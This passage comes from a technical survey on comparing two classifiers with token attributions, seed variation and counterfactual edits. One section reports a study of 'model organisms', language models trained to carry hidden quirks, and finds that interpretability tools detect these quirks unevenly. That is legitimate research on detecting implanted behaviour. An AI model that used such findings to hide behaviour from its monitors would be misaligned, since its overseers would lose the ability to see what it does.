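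Giving each prompt token a single score for the whole answer removes most of these numbers. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does this by scoring the log-probability of the complete answer, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages the scores over the generation steps. Either approach reduces the 500,000 scores to 1,000, but effects on different parts of the answer can then cancel. Suppose an answer reads "Rest at home, but call a doctor if it gets worse", and "mild" in the prompt adds 2 to the log-probability of the first half and subtracts 2 from that of the second. Its score for the whole answer is zero, the same as for a word with no effect.

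### Averaging by word

A developer can describe a model's behaviour over a whole test set by averaging each word's scores across all the texts in which it occurs. Gholizadeh and Zhou point out that the resulting list is as long as the dictionary, about 30,000 tokens for BERT. They also note that the list does not separate the joint effects of words from their individual effects, and that the absence of a word can matter too. A reader can sort the list and look only at the top, but averaging may still hide the difference between two models.

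Suppose a test set has four reviews, and let f and g be the log-odds that two models give to "positive". Both are 0 for the empty text and for "not" alone. Adding "not" to a review leaves f unchanged but reverses the sign of g. The table shows the models' outputs and exact Shapley values.

| Review | Output of f | Scores in f | Output of g | Scores in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +2 | good +2 | +3 | good +3 |
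| "not good" | +2 | not 0, good +2 | −1 | not −2, good +1 |
| "bad" | −2 | bad −2 | −3 | bad −3 |
| "not bad" | −2 | not 0, bad −2 | +1 | not +2, bad −1 |

In both models, "good" has an average score of +2, "bad" has −2 and "not" has 0. The two lists of averages are identical, yet the models disagree on half of the reviews. Model f gives "not good" an 88% probability of being positive, while model g gives it 27%.

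The scores for individual reviews show the disagreement, since "not" scores 0 in f and −2 or +2 in g, but averaging the scores across reviews removes it. Averaging their absolute values instead would give "not" 0 in f and 2 in g. A reader would learn that "not" matters more in g, but not what it does there. Averaging over pairs of words would separate "not good" from "good", but a vocabulary of 30,000 words has 900 million ordered pairs, and most of the pairs that occur would be too rare to average.

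Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, show how such lists turn out on real data. They use a method called Anchor, which keeps one word of a text, randomly replaces the others and checks whether the prediction stays the same. If it nearly always does, the word counts as an anchor. Running the published program directly on 10,000 documents took almost two days. Better code cut this to a little over an hour, and their shortcuts made the calculation up to 30 times faster, so it now takes minutes.

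The comparison also depends on how the results are combined. Ranking words by how often they are anchors favours common words, while ranking them by the share of their occurrences that are anchors favours rare ones. For genuine toy reviews in a spam-detection task, the first ranking began with "not", "but", "it" and "the", and the second with "narrower", "tipping" and "expanding". Mor and colleagues designed a third ranking that allows for noise in the anchors. It removed most of the filler and included "disappointment", "broke" and "small", but "not" still came first, and the list didn't show what it negated. Word sense is lost too. "Hand" topped the list for positive tweets about the coronavirus, usually because people were talking about hand sanitiser, but readers would have to go back to the tweets to learn that.

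The listed words did affect the model. Mor and colleagues appended "I bought hand sanitizers" to tweets with the opposite label, and accuracy fell by 44%. When they left "hand" out of the sentence, accuracy fell by 2%. A developer could run the same test on two models and get a single number for each.

These lists are limited evidence of how A and B differ. Mor and colleagues used only texts of up to 200 characters, because longer ones gave fewer anchors and less meaningful results, and a 200-token review is several times that length. Their shortcuts also changed about four of the top 20 words while the model stayed the same, so a four-word difference between the lists for A and B could come from the method alone.

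### Scoring sentences, phrases or content words

Scoring sentences instead of tokens reduces both the computation and the number of scores to read. A 200-token review with ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, so a program can compute exact Shapley values for them. The 240,000 token scores for the disputed reviews become 12,000 sentence scores. Zafar and colleagues also found that sentence scores were more repeatable when they removed whole sentences at a time. Over ten runs of SHAP on the same model and text, the top-ranked sentences overlapped more between runs than the top-ranked tokens did, for every dataset and model they tried. Adding up token scores within each sentence often made the ranking less stable.

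They also tested whether people find highlighted sentences easier to use than highlighted words. Participants judged whether a movie review was positive or whether a Wikipedia article was promotional. Some saw plain text, and others saw the text with the highest-scoring 10% highlighted, either as separate words or as whole sentences.

| Highlighting | Correct on movie reviews | Correct on Wikipedia articles |
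|---|---|---|
| **None** | 87% | 62% |
| **Words** | 80% | 61% |
| **Sentences** | 84% | 65% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are a more effective unit than words, but their figures support this only weakly. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between words and sentences was not significant on either task. The three groups differed significantly on the movie reviews, where people without any highlights did best, but not on the Wikipedia articles. Participants were also judging the text with the help of one model's scores, not comparing two models.

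For a short text with only one sentence, the sentence score only repeats the model's output. "Good but slow" scores +1 in A and −1 in B, and these scores don't show how much "good" and "slow" each contributed.

CafGa lets the user choose which units of text to score. In one example, a language model had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scoring whole sentences identified the two relevant ones. The user then made phrases such as "signature and only dish" separate units, and a measure of how well the scores matched the model's behaviour rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Ten people made explanations with the tool. Four experts compared these with the output of two automatic methods and preferred the human-made explanation 64% of the time.

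That study was small and measured how helpful explanations of a single model seemed. To compare two models, a person would have to divide the text of 600 reviews into groups by hand and use the same groups for both. The choice of groups could also favour one model. Someone who starts from model A's scores will separate the phrases that matter in A, and may leave a phrase that matters only in B inside a larger group.

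*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) presents ConceptX, a method that scores only the prompt's content words, such as nouns and verbs, instead of grouping words. It calls these words concepts, but they are different from the latent concepts inside a model. ConceptX removes or replaces some of these words, has the model write a new reply, and measures how close the reply's meaning is to a target text, which can be the model's original reply or a reference text. With a shared reference text, a developer could measure two models against the same target without making either model score words it would not have written.

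Amara and colleagues report that leaving out the other words halves the computing time, though it still grows exponentially, and that the method can miss negation. In the four reviews, for example, ConceptX keeps "not" in place and changes only "good", so for the log-odds of "not good" it gives "good" a score of +2 in f and −1 in g. The scores show that the models differ, but they attribute the difference to the wrong word.

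Two models may differ in how much they depend on the omitted words. In a sentiment task, Amara and colleagues removed the top-scored word from each sentence and measured the change in sentiment. For Gemma-3-4B, a method that scores every token found more influential words than any version of ConceptX, with a change of 0.333 against 0.297 for the best version. For Mistral-7B, ConceptX was slightly ahead, at 0.253 against 0.236. Their explanation is that Gemma depends more on words like "not" and "no", and Mistral more on content words. The evidence is indirect, because a separate classifier measured the change in sentiment.

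ConceptX gave a clearer comparison when the researchers chose which word to examine in advance. Amara and colleagues added "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to prompts that tend to draw stereotyped replies, and checked how highly each model's scores ranked the gender word. The scores were lower for GPT-4o mini than for Gemma and Mistral, which suggests that its replies depended less on gender. This result is easy to understand, but finding it required someone to suspect beforehand that gender mattered.

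### Clustering scores from many texts

Ebert and colleagues look for patterns that nobody has named in advance. They turn each text into a vector with one score for every token in the vocabulary, keep the five highest, and set the rest to zero. A standard clustering program then groups texts whose high-scoring tokens are similar. This preserves information about which words score highly together in the same text, which averaging by word loses.

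One analysis grouped 2,500 movie reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative into five clusters. In one cluster, the top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Of the reviews in this cluster, 98% contained a rating such as "3 / 10", which the model could use to classify them without the rest of the text. The cluster included half of all the reviews with such a rating. The result depended on the scoring method, since Integrated Gradients did poorly on the same task.

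Ebert and colleagues studied one model at a time. For A and B, which share a tokenizer, a developer could cluster both sets of vectors together and look for clusters whose vectors come mostly from one model. But the vectors do not record word order. They can show that "not" and "good" both scored highly in a review, but not whether the review said "not good, just cheap" or "good, not just cheap".

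Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022), in *IMACS*, built a method of this kind specifically to compare two models, in their case image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Choose 100 images for each model, with equal numbers of each kind of correct and incorrect prediction.
2. Cut each image into 16 squares, use a cheap method to find the five most influential, and compute Shapley values for those.
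3. Use a third image model to turn each square into a list of numbers, and cluster squares that look alike.
4. Compare the two models' average scores within each cluster.

The method uses the third model because the internal numbers of one classifier have no fixed meaning in another. Schoop and colleagues tested the method on two flower classifiers, one of them trained on data in which half of the sunflower pictures had a watermark. On test images with watermarks in every class, the normal classifier was 95.1% accurate and the other 79.6%. One cluster consisted almost entirely of watermarks. Its average score was near zero for the normal classifier and the highest of any cluster for the other, so a reader could see the cause of the lower accuracy in a single picture.

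They had planted that difference themselves, and in their other example the two models had learned from different satellite images. Neither example compares models trained on the same data. The method also discards most of each image, and Schoop and colleagues acknowledge that a square can be hard to interpret without its surroundings. This would be a bigger problem for text. If some phrases were cut between "not" and "good", a cluster of phrases containing "good" would mix praise with complaints.

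### Expensive or impossible

A few runs of a model can now usually give a usable score for every token in a long prompt, so the computational claim that token scores do not scale is largely out of date. It still holds for exact Shapley values on long texts, for complete lists of interactions, and to some extent for models that a developer can reach only through a paid service.

Summarising token scores is a different problem, and more computing does not solve it. The four short reviews produce only twelve scores, all exact, yet the averages still hide a disagreement on half of the reviews. Token scores can sometimes be summarised. Clustering exposed the movie ratings and the watermark because each recurred and a reader could recognise it out of context. Two classifiers that differ only in their random seed are less likely to differ in this way. If A and B both use "good", "slow" and "not"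 but combine them differently, a list of words does not show the difference.

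## Explanations that differ when behaviour does not

A and B give the same label to 9,400 of the 10,000 test reviews. Their token scores on those reviews can still differ widely, because two training runs rarely produce the same network. So a developer who sees that "slow" scores −1 in A and −2 in B can't tell from this alone whether the difference is related to the models' behaviour. The same problem arises when comparing two training recipes. A difference between their models' scores means little unless it is larger than the variation between models retrained with the same recipe.

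### Testing a difference against retraining variation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether two ways of fine-tuning produce classifiers that rely on different words. Recipe P adjusts all the weights of a pretrained model, and recipe Q adjusts only a small added set. Both use the same labelled reviews. The test goes like this:

1. Train five models with each recipe, changing only the random seed.
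2. Score the same reviews under all ten models, with the same explanation method, baseline and output.
3. For every pair of models, measure how far apart their scores are, for instance as 1 minus the correlation between them, averaged over the reviews.
4. Compare the average distance between models from different recipes with the average distance between models from the same recipe.
5. Check whether chance could have produced the excess.

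The distances in this table are invented, and show two ways the test could come out.

| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from P | 10 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Both from Q | 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| One from each | 25 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

In outcome 1, a developer who had trained only one model per recipe would probably have found a distance of about 0.45, with scores correlating at only 0.55, and could have mistaken this for evidence that the recipes teach different cues. Two models from the same recipe are 0.44 apart on average, so the recipes add almost nothing to the distance. In outcome 2 they add 0.19.

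In the last step, the developer should shuffle the models rather than the distances, because each model appears in nine of the 45 distances and so the distances are not independent. There are 126 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five. If the true division gives a larger excess than any of the other 125, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. With three models per recipe there are only ten divisions, so the probability cannot be lower than 1 in 10.

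Testing whether a program can tell two models' explanations apart is easier, but the result is almost no use. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained four image networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. They then fitted a simple classifier to guess which of two networks a set of SHAP scores came from. It was right 97% to 98% of the time for every pair, although they measured this on the same examples they had fitted it to, which inflates the figure somewhat. A developer who got 98% for a model from P and a model from Q would therefore learn nothing about the recipes, because a change of seed alone can produce the same result.

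The choice of distance also matters, since fine detail can vary between seeds while a coarser pattern stays the same. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares image classifiers using correlations computed from their score maps. It notes that the maps can vary with the seed, but finds the correlations stable across retraining runs.

Since A and B are two runs of the same recipe, they should be compared differently, by testing whether their explanations are further apart on the reviews where they disagree. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of this for image classifiers. The distances between two classifiers' explanations are split into two groups, one from images that both classifiers got right and the other from images that only one got right. The measure is based on the threshold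 that best separates the two groups. For A and B, the groups would come from 8,900 and 600 reviews respectively. If no threshold separates them better than chance, the differences between the explanations have no visible connection with the disagreements.

If the scores satisfy completeness and A and B have equal baseline outputs, their scores must differ on a disputed review, because the models' log-odds have opposite signs and the scores must therefore add up to different totals. On an agreed review, the scores could be identical. Some of the separation between disputed and agreed reviews therefore follows from completeness alone. A fairer comparison would match the reviews by the gap in log-odds, for example by pairing a disagreement of +0.3 and −0.3 with an agreement of +0.9 and +0.3.

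Influence scores for training examples and the features of sparse autoencoders also vary with the seed, so they need such tests just as token scores do. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines the autoencoder features, and later sections cover both kinds of explanation. A control model, like the one that Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned on good medical advice, doesn't replace the test, because it has its own seed too.

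### Two hundred models that differ only in seed

To measure variation from retraining, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same 8,000 articles. Each run's seed set the starting weights of the classifier on top, the order of the articles, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

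Accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. To rule out quality as the cause of any difference, Bogaert and colleagues kept 100 models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and used only texts that all the models labelled the same way. They scored the tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the tokens. The method uses no random sampling, so it always gives the same scores for the same model and text.

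They computed correlations for two short news texts of about 50 tokens each. Identical explanations would give 1 and random ones 0.

| Models kept | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 most accurate | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 100 closest in accuracy | 0.13 | 0.38 |

These figures are very low for models that have nearly the same accuracy and give the same labels on these texts. Selecting the models more strictly hardly changed the figures, so differences in accuracy do not explain them.

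On one news article, two of three models gave high scores to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third emphasised nouns for political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union". A reader who compared the first model with the third could plausibly have concluded that one attends to structure and the other to content, but would have concluded from the first two that the models work alike.

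Two texts are few, and the large gap between them suggests that stability depends on the input. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, looked into what it depends on. They again fine-tuned 200 models per task, with CamemBERT for French texts and RoBERTa for English ones, kept those of equivalent accuracy, and used texts that all of them labelled alike. They varied three things:

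- **Context.** The models had to tell ten-word sentences containing "John" from the same kind of sentence containing "James". The scores were almost perfectly stable, with nearly all the weight on the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence made them slightly less stable, and the difference was significant for all but one of the texts compared.
- **Class.** Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that the second class had no marker of its own and a model could recognise it only by the absence of "John". For that class, stability fell to about 0.7.
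- **Task.** Scores were less stable for news and opinion articles than for scientific abstracts about galaxies or number theory, where the vocabulary gives the answer away.

Context had the smallest effect and task the largest. But the comparison of tasks is the least controlled, because the articles were longer than the abstracts and in another language, so the underlying model also differed.

The 0.7 is not directly comparable with the earlier correlations of 0.15 and 0.42, because the two papers use different measures. Bogaert and colleagues in effect correlated one model's scores with another's. Loncour and colleagues correlated each model's scores with the average over all the other models, which cancels much of the variation. If every pair of models correlates at r, one model's correlation with the average of many others is about √r. So 0.7 corresponds to about 0.49 between two single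 models, while 0.15 and 0.42 would become about 0.39 and 0.65 against an average. Comparing A with B involves two single models, so the lower, pairwise figures apply.

Neither paper tested sentiment classifiers. If the pattern carries over, A and B should have similar scores on a review that contains "terrible", and less similar scores on a review that is lukewarm only because it lacks praise. Either way, token scores are poor at representing absence, since a method can't score a word that isn't in the text.

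### Which source of randomness changes explanations most

A seed usually controls several random elements at once. Apicella and colleagues, whose pools of 100 models were discussed earlier with the Rashomon set, varied the initial weights, the data order and dropout one at a time. They compared two models' explanations by measuring how many of the highest-scoring features, such as the top 10%, the models shared. They used only inputs that both models labelled the same way, and repeated the comparison with four explanation methods.

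On tabular data, models that differed only in their initial weights generally shared the fewest top features, about as few as models that also differed in data order and dropout. Models that differed only in data order or only in dropout shared more. The four methods gave similar patterns, so the result probably does not depend on which one is used.

How often two models disagree about labels is a poor guide to how alike their explanations are, so each has to be measured separately. Initial weights had the largest effect on both in the tabular data, but the two did not change together in the image data. As Apicella and colleagues widened the accuracy tolerance and so admitted more models, the share of CIFAR-10 images that received conflicting labels rose to as much as half, while the overlap between explanations hardly changed. Part of that rise occurred because a larger set of models is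 more likely to include one that disagrees with the rest.

The image networks also showed much smaller differences between the sources of randomness. Apicella and colleagues used one architecture for tables and another for images, so they can't tell whether the data or the architecture caused this.

They tested no language models, and applying their result to A and B isn't straightforward. Two models pretrained from scratch with different seeds start with entirely different weights. A and B start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the small classifier on top, data order and dropout. Data order and dropout were the milder influences in the tabular experiments. But the 200 CamemBERT models also shared their pretrained weights, and their explanations still varied greatly.

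### The same behaviour, easy or hard to detect

Tools that read a language model's internal activations have a problem similar to that of the token scores used to explain classifiers. A developer using these tools may take a failure to find something as evidence that it is absent.

Researchers often test such tools on model organisms, which are models trained to show a known odd behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 of them from two small language models. Some gave false advice about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever the topic was military. The team used up to seven training methods for each behaviour, including training on example conversations, invented documents, and pairs of better and worse answers. They adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it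 about equally often, usually within six percentage points of a reference model.

The tools' success still varied widely. The logit lens, for example, converts activations into probabilities for words. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference in activations between each trained model and the original, and added up the probabilities of words related to the behaviour. The table compares two of the submarine models. One learned the habit from answer pairs mixed into the original training pipeline, and the other from example conversations added afterwards.

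| | Answer pairs in the pipeline | Conversations added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Military prompts with submarines in the answer** | 80.5% | 75.2% |
| **Logit lens, last layer** | 0.034 | 0.687 |
| **Logit lens, second-to-last layer** | 0.012 | 0.003 |

At the last layer, the signal is 20 times stronger in the model that mentions submarines slightly less often, but one layer earlier it is weaker in that model. A developer who looked at only one layer of each model could draw opposite conclusions about which one had the habit, depending on the layer. Asking each model a few questions about military history would have shown that both do.

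Another tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On average, its descriptions led to a correct identification of the behaviour 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time for models that had learned the behaviour by training on another model organism's answers. Both groups showed the behaviour about equally often. Szablewski and colleagues also estimated how often the procedure finds a behaviour that isn't there, by checking the descriptions of one family of models for the behaviour of another. This happened at most 6.4% of the time, so false alarms don't explain the gap.

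Szablewski and colleagues partly compared this spread with retraining variation. They trained the cake models with three different data orders, and the tools' results changed far less between orders than between training methods. By the test above, the differences come from the training methods rather than from retraining variation. However, the tools revealed little about the cake models under any order, so the results were all close to zero and had little room to vary. The researchers did not have the resources to repeat the check on a behaviour that was easier to detect.

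These models did not all learn from the same data, because different training methods need different material. But even when the behaviour and training method stayed the same, using a new set of training data changed how easily the tools detected the submarine habit. Two models may behave identically even if a tool finds a behaviour in one and nothing in the other.

### Different cues or a noisy method

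The explanations may differ because the models themselves differ. Two equally accurate classifiers can rely on different words, and a good explanation method should then score the words differently for each classifier. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* considers this a problem even for methods that describe each model faithfully, because the explanation still depends on which model training happened to produce.

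Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that such variation is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose "slow" and "late" nearly always occur together in complaints about delivery. A model can rely more on either word and perform equally well, so some seeds produce models that rely more on "slow" and others produce models that rely more on "late". A ranking of words that is faithful to each model has to change order between the two kinds of model, while one that is stable under retraining has to keep the same order. No ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable unless it leaves the two words tied. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP computes the right values for each model here, and the instability comes from explaining one model at a time.

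They also offer a test for whether the order of two features is settled. To run it, you train at least five models, take the difference in importance between the two features in each, and divide the average difference by its standard error. Suppose the differences between "slow" and "late" in five models are +0.6, −0.4, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.3 (again invented). The average is 0.1 and the standard error 0.23, which gives 0.43, far below the 1.96 that the test requires. So the order of the two words isn't settled for the recipe, even if it is within A and within B. Averaging the scores over 25 or more models makes the ranking stable, but the average describes the recipe, so it can't explain why A and B disagree.

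The theorem shows that correct scores can vary between seeds, but not that the variation in any particular study comes from correct scores. Bogaert and colleagues don't settle that question for their own study. One possibility they raise is that a single number per token is too simple a format for what these models do, so that small differences between models become large differences between explanations.

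Running the method again on the same model is an easy way to measure some of its noise. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) generates ten explanations of one prediction and averages the correlations between them. If two runs of Kernel SHAP correlate at only 0.6 on A, and also at 0.6 on B, then a correlation of 0.55 between A's scores and B's is almost as high as the method allows. Dividing 0.55 by 0.6 gives an estimate of 0.92 for the correlation without sampling noise. Layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients involve no sampling, so they give the same scores on every run, but those scores can still describe the model badly.

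To find out whether a difference in scores reflects a difference between models, a developer has to change the input and see what happens. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* rates an explanation by two such effects: changing the words it marks as relevant should change the prediction, and changing the others should not. With two models, one can also exchange the explanations. Take reviews that A and B label alike, delete the five words with the highest scores in A, and measure how much each model's support for its label falls. Then do the same with the five highest-scoring words in B. These results are invented:

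| Words deleted | Fall in A's log-odds | Fall in B's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A's top five | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| B's top five | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Here, deleting the words in each list has the most effect on the model the list came from, so the models rely on different words. If all four numbers were about 1.2, the models would respond to both lists in the same way, and a reader could learn nothing about A and B from the difference between the lists. The result depends on deletion being a fair way to remove a word, which the earlier sections gave reasons to doubt.

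The most convincing evidence comes from natural texts that contain one cue without the other. If A relies on "slow" and B on "late", they should respond differently to reviews of a delivery that was slow but arrived on the promised day. The HANS sentences separated cues in this way for the 100 BERT copies, and revealed differences that the ordinary test examples had not shown. Finding those differences required no explanation method, but someone had to guess which cue to test.

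## Counterfactual examples: edits that belong to one model's decision boundary

If a classifier calls "I liked the movie" positive and "I hated the movie" negative, the second sentence is a counterfactual for the first, and the pair shows that the verb can decide the label. Unlike a list of token scores, a counterfactual is ordinary text, so a person can read it and any model can classify it. Programs can also search for counterfactuals, so nobody has to guess which cue to test. But the search looks for edits that change one particular model's answer, which is a problem when comparing two models because the same edits may not change the other model's answer.

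### Finding the smallest edit

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, define a counterfactual as the solution to an optimisation problem. Given a text x, a classifier f and a different label y′, find

x_cf = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′.

Here d measures the size of the edit, for instance the number of words changed. A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that it labels differently, so the closest counterfactual lies just across the boundary from x. A good counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning it reads like a text the classifier might really receive.

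No program can try every edit. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 200-token review has 6 million possible edits that replace one token and about 18 trillion that replace two. HotFlip (2018) uses gradients to estimate which replacements would change the output most, but does not check whether the result makes sense. MiCE and CLOSS (both 2021) replace important words with plausible alternatives, which CLOSS gets from a model trained to fill in missing words. Polyjuice (2021) is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of sentences and their counterfactuals, and the user can request a type of edit, such as negation. FIZLE (2024) prompts a large language model to make the edit.

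McAleese and Keane tested five counterfactual methods on BERT classifiers. The older substitution methods were good at changing the label. The newer methods based on large language models produced more natural text but often left the label unchanged. This is to be expected because Polyjuice and FIZLE don't check their edits against the classifier.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, add this check. Their method, iFlip, works as follows:

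1. A language model receives the text, its current label and a target label, and writes an edited version.
2. The classifier labels the edited version. If it gives the target label, the search stops.
3. Otherwise the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of high-scoring words, or the language model's own written criticism of its edit. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and written criticism as feedback, iFlip changed a BERT classifier's label on 90.0% of news articles, compared with 41.6% for FIZLE with the same editor. When rewriting continued after the first label change, later rewrites often undid it.

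### An exact comparison for linear models

Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, proposed comparing two models' counterfactuals for the same input. They argue that two models can agree on every test example for different reasons, and that a list of disagreements would not show this. Their definition covers only inputs that both models label correctly. For the review classifiers A and B, that includes 8,900 reviews but excludes the 600 on which they disagree.

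For linear classifiers the comparison is exact. Let x be a list of numbers, and let a classifier answer +1 or −1 according to the sign of wᵀx, where the weight vector w has length 1. The closest point on the boundary is

x_cf = x − (wᵀx) w,

and the smallest further step changes the label. The edit, x_cf − x, is therefore parallel to w. Artelt and colleagues conclude that the cosine of the angle between two models' edits equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions.

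Take the input x = (2, 1) and two models with different weights:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| **Output wᵀx** | 2 | 2 |
| **Counterfactual** | (0, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| **Edit** | (−2, 0) | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| **Length of edit** | 2 | 2 |

The cosine between the edits is (2 × 1.2 + 0 × 1.6) / (2 × 2) = 0.6, the same as the cosine between the weight vectors, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The models give this input the same label and the same output, and both need an edit of length 2 to change their answer. But a developer could learn, without seeing the weights, that the first model's edit changes only the first number, while the second model's edit changes both, the second more than the first.

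The sign of the cosine is reliable only where the models agree. At x = (1, −2) their outputs are 1 and −1, so the edits are (−1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the cosine is −0.6. The weights haven't changed, but one edit now goes from the positive side to the negative and the other from negative to positive. A developer would have to reverse the sign when the models disagree on an input.

Artelt and colleagues also proved that similar linear models have similar counterfactuals. The distance between the two counterfactuals is at most √8 · ‖x‖ · √(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the weight vectors. In the example this limit is 4, and the actual distance is about 1.8.

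Close to any one input, a linear function approximates a neural network, so Artelt and colleagues use the gradient there in place of the edit, because it takes less computation. They tested their approach on tables, sensor readings and similar data, but not on text. In one test they trained a decision tree on loan applicants aged up to 35, then retrained it with older applicants included. Counterfactuals for the new tree showed that it would sometimes accept a rejected applicant who asked for a larger loan, which anyone at a bank would recognise as a mistake. However, the two trees had learned from different data.

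### Why text is different

A text can have many closest counterfactuals, whereas an input to a linear classifier has exactly one. Suppose A and B both label "The food was good and the service was quick" positive, and both would switch to negative if either "good" became "bad" or "quick" became "slow". Both edits change one word, so the search could return the first for A and the second for B. A reader would then think that A relies on the food and B on the service, although the two models respond identically to both edits.

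Artelt and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each counterfactual is unique or that a fixed rule breaks ties. iFlip has no such rule. Its language model chooses words partly at random, so two runs on A alone can produce different edits. A developer would first need to measure that variation, as with repeated runs of Kernel SHAP.

Wang and colleagues note that the editing model often rephrases whole sentences even when the feedback points to particular words, so a reader can't tell which changes mattered. Tendencies like this can also make two classifiers look alike, because the same model wrote the counterfactuals for both.

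Making the edits as small as possible doesn't solve the problem. Artelt and colleagues warn that the closest counterfactual is very often an adversarial example, a change that exploits a quirk of the model and means little to a person. Plausible counterfactuals usually lie further away, so they show less exactly where the boundary is.

### Trying one classifier's edits on another

Wang and colleagues measured how much an edit depends on the classifier it was made for. They made edits for BERT classifiers and tested them on RoBERTa classifiers trained for the same tasks, which covered movie reviews (IMDb), news topics (AG News) and sentence pairs (SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI). For SNLI, the editor changed either the premise or the hypothesis, the sentence that may or may not follow from the premise.

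The table shows how often the edits changed RoBERTa's label. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the edits and used written criticism as feedback for the iFlip ones.

| Edits | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **iFlip, made for RoBERTa** | 100% | 91.5% | 73.0% | 81.5% |
| **iFlip, made for BERT** | 94.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% | 72.6% |
| **FIZLE, made for neither** | 95.6% | 34.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% |

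Edits made for BERT worked on RoBERTa 6 to 13 percentage points less often than edits made for RoBERTa itself. The edits' success is therefore partly specific to the model they were made for, though most of the BERT edits still worked on RoBERTa.

The FIZLE row suggests why. In three of the four columns, edits that no classifier had checked changed RoBERTa's label more often than edits made for BERT. On SNLI, they changed it slightly more often than even the edits made for RoBERTa. These edits probably work because they change what the text means. If an editor turns praise into a complaint, any competent classifier will change its answer, so the edit doesn't show how two classifiers differ. iFlip with Llama 3.3 70B needed an average of only 0.01 extra rounds per movie review, so BERT had almost no influence on those edits beyond accepting the first attempt.

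The edits depend much more on the classifier for AG News, and another experiment by Wang and colleagues helps show where this dependence comes from. The feedback in that experiment was a list of words with high SHAP scores. When the scores came from BERT and BERT's predictions also determined when to stop editing, the edits changed RoBERTa's label on 79.4% of the articles. This rose to 90.5% when RoBERTa's predictions determined when to stop, and was 88.5% when the scores came from RoBERTa too. So the edits are tied to one model mainly by the stopping decision, and the source of the feedback matters little. Wang and colleagues also believe that stopping early helps edits transfer to other models, but their transfer test can't show this because every iFlip run in it stopped early.

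BERT and RoBERTa also had different pretraining. A and B began from the same pretrained weights, so edits would probably transfer between them more often. For a developer comparing A with B, the informative edits are those that change only one model's label, turning a review on which the models agreed into one on which they disagree.

### Human edits for both models

People can write edits without consulting any model. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) began with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Paid workers rewrote each review so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or absent while everything else stayed the same. One edit of the service changes "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The finished dataset has 15,089 texts, and five people rated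 each from one to five stars.

The effect of an edit on a model is the change in the model's output, f(x′) − f(x). For two models, a developer can subtract one effect from the other:

[f(x′) − f(x)] − [g(x′) − g(x)].

If making the waiter friendly raises A's log-odds by 1 and B's by 3, B responds more strongly to the service in this review. Unlike token scores, this subtraction needs no stand-in for a missing word, because x and x′ are both complete reviews.

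Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the star rating, using five random seeds. They then averaged the effects of changing each aspect from negative to positive, measured in stars:

| Aspect | Effect on human ratings | Effect on BERT | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Food** | 1.84 | 1.90 | 0.03 |
| **Service** | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.04 |
| **Ambiance** | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.01 |
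| **Noise** | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

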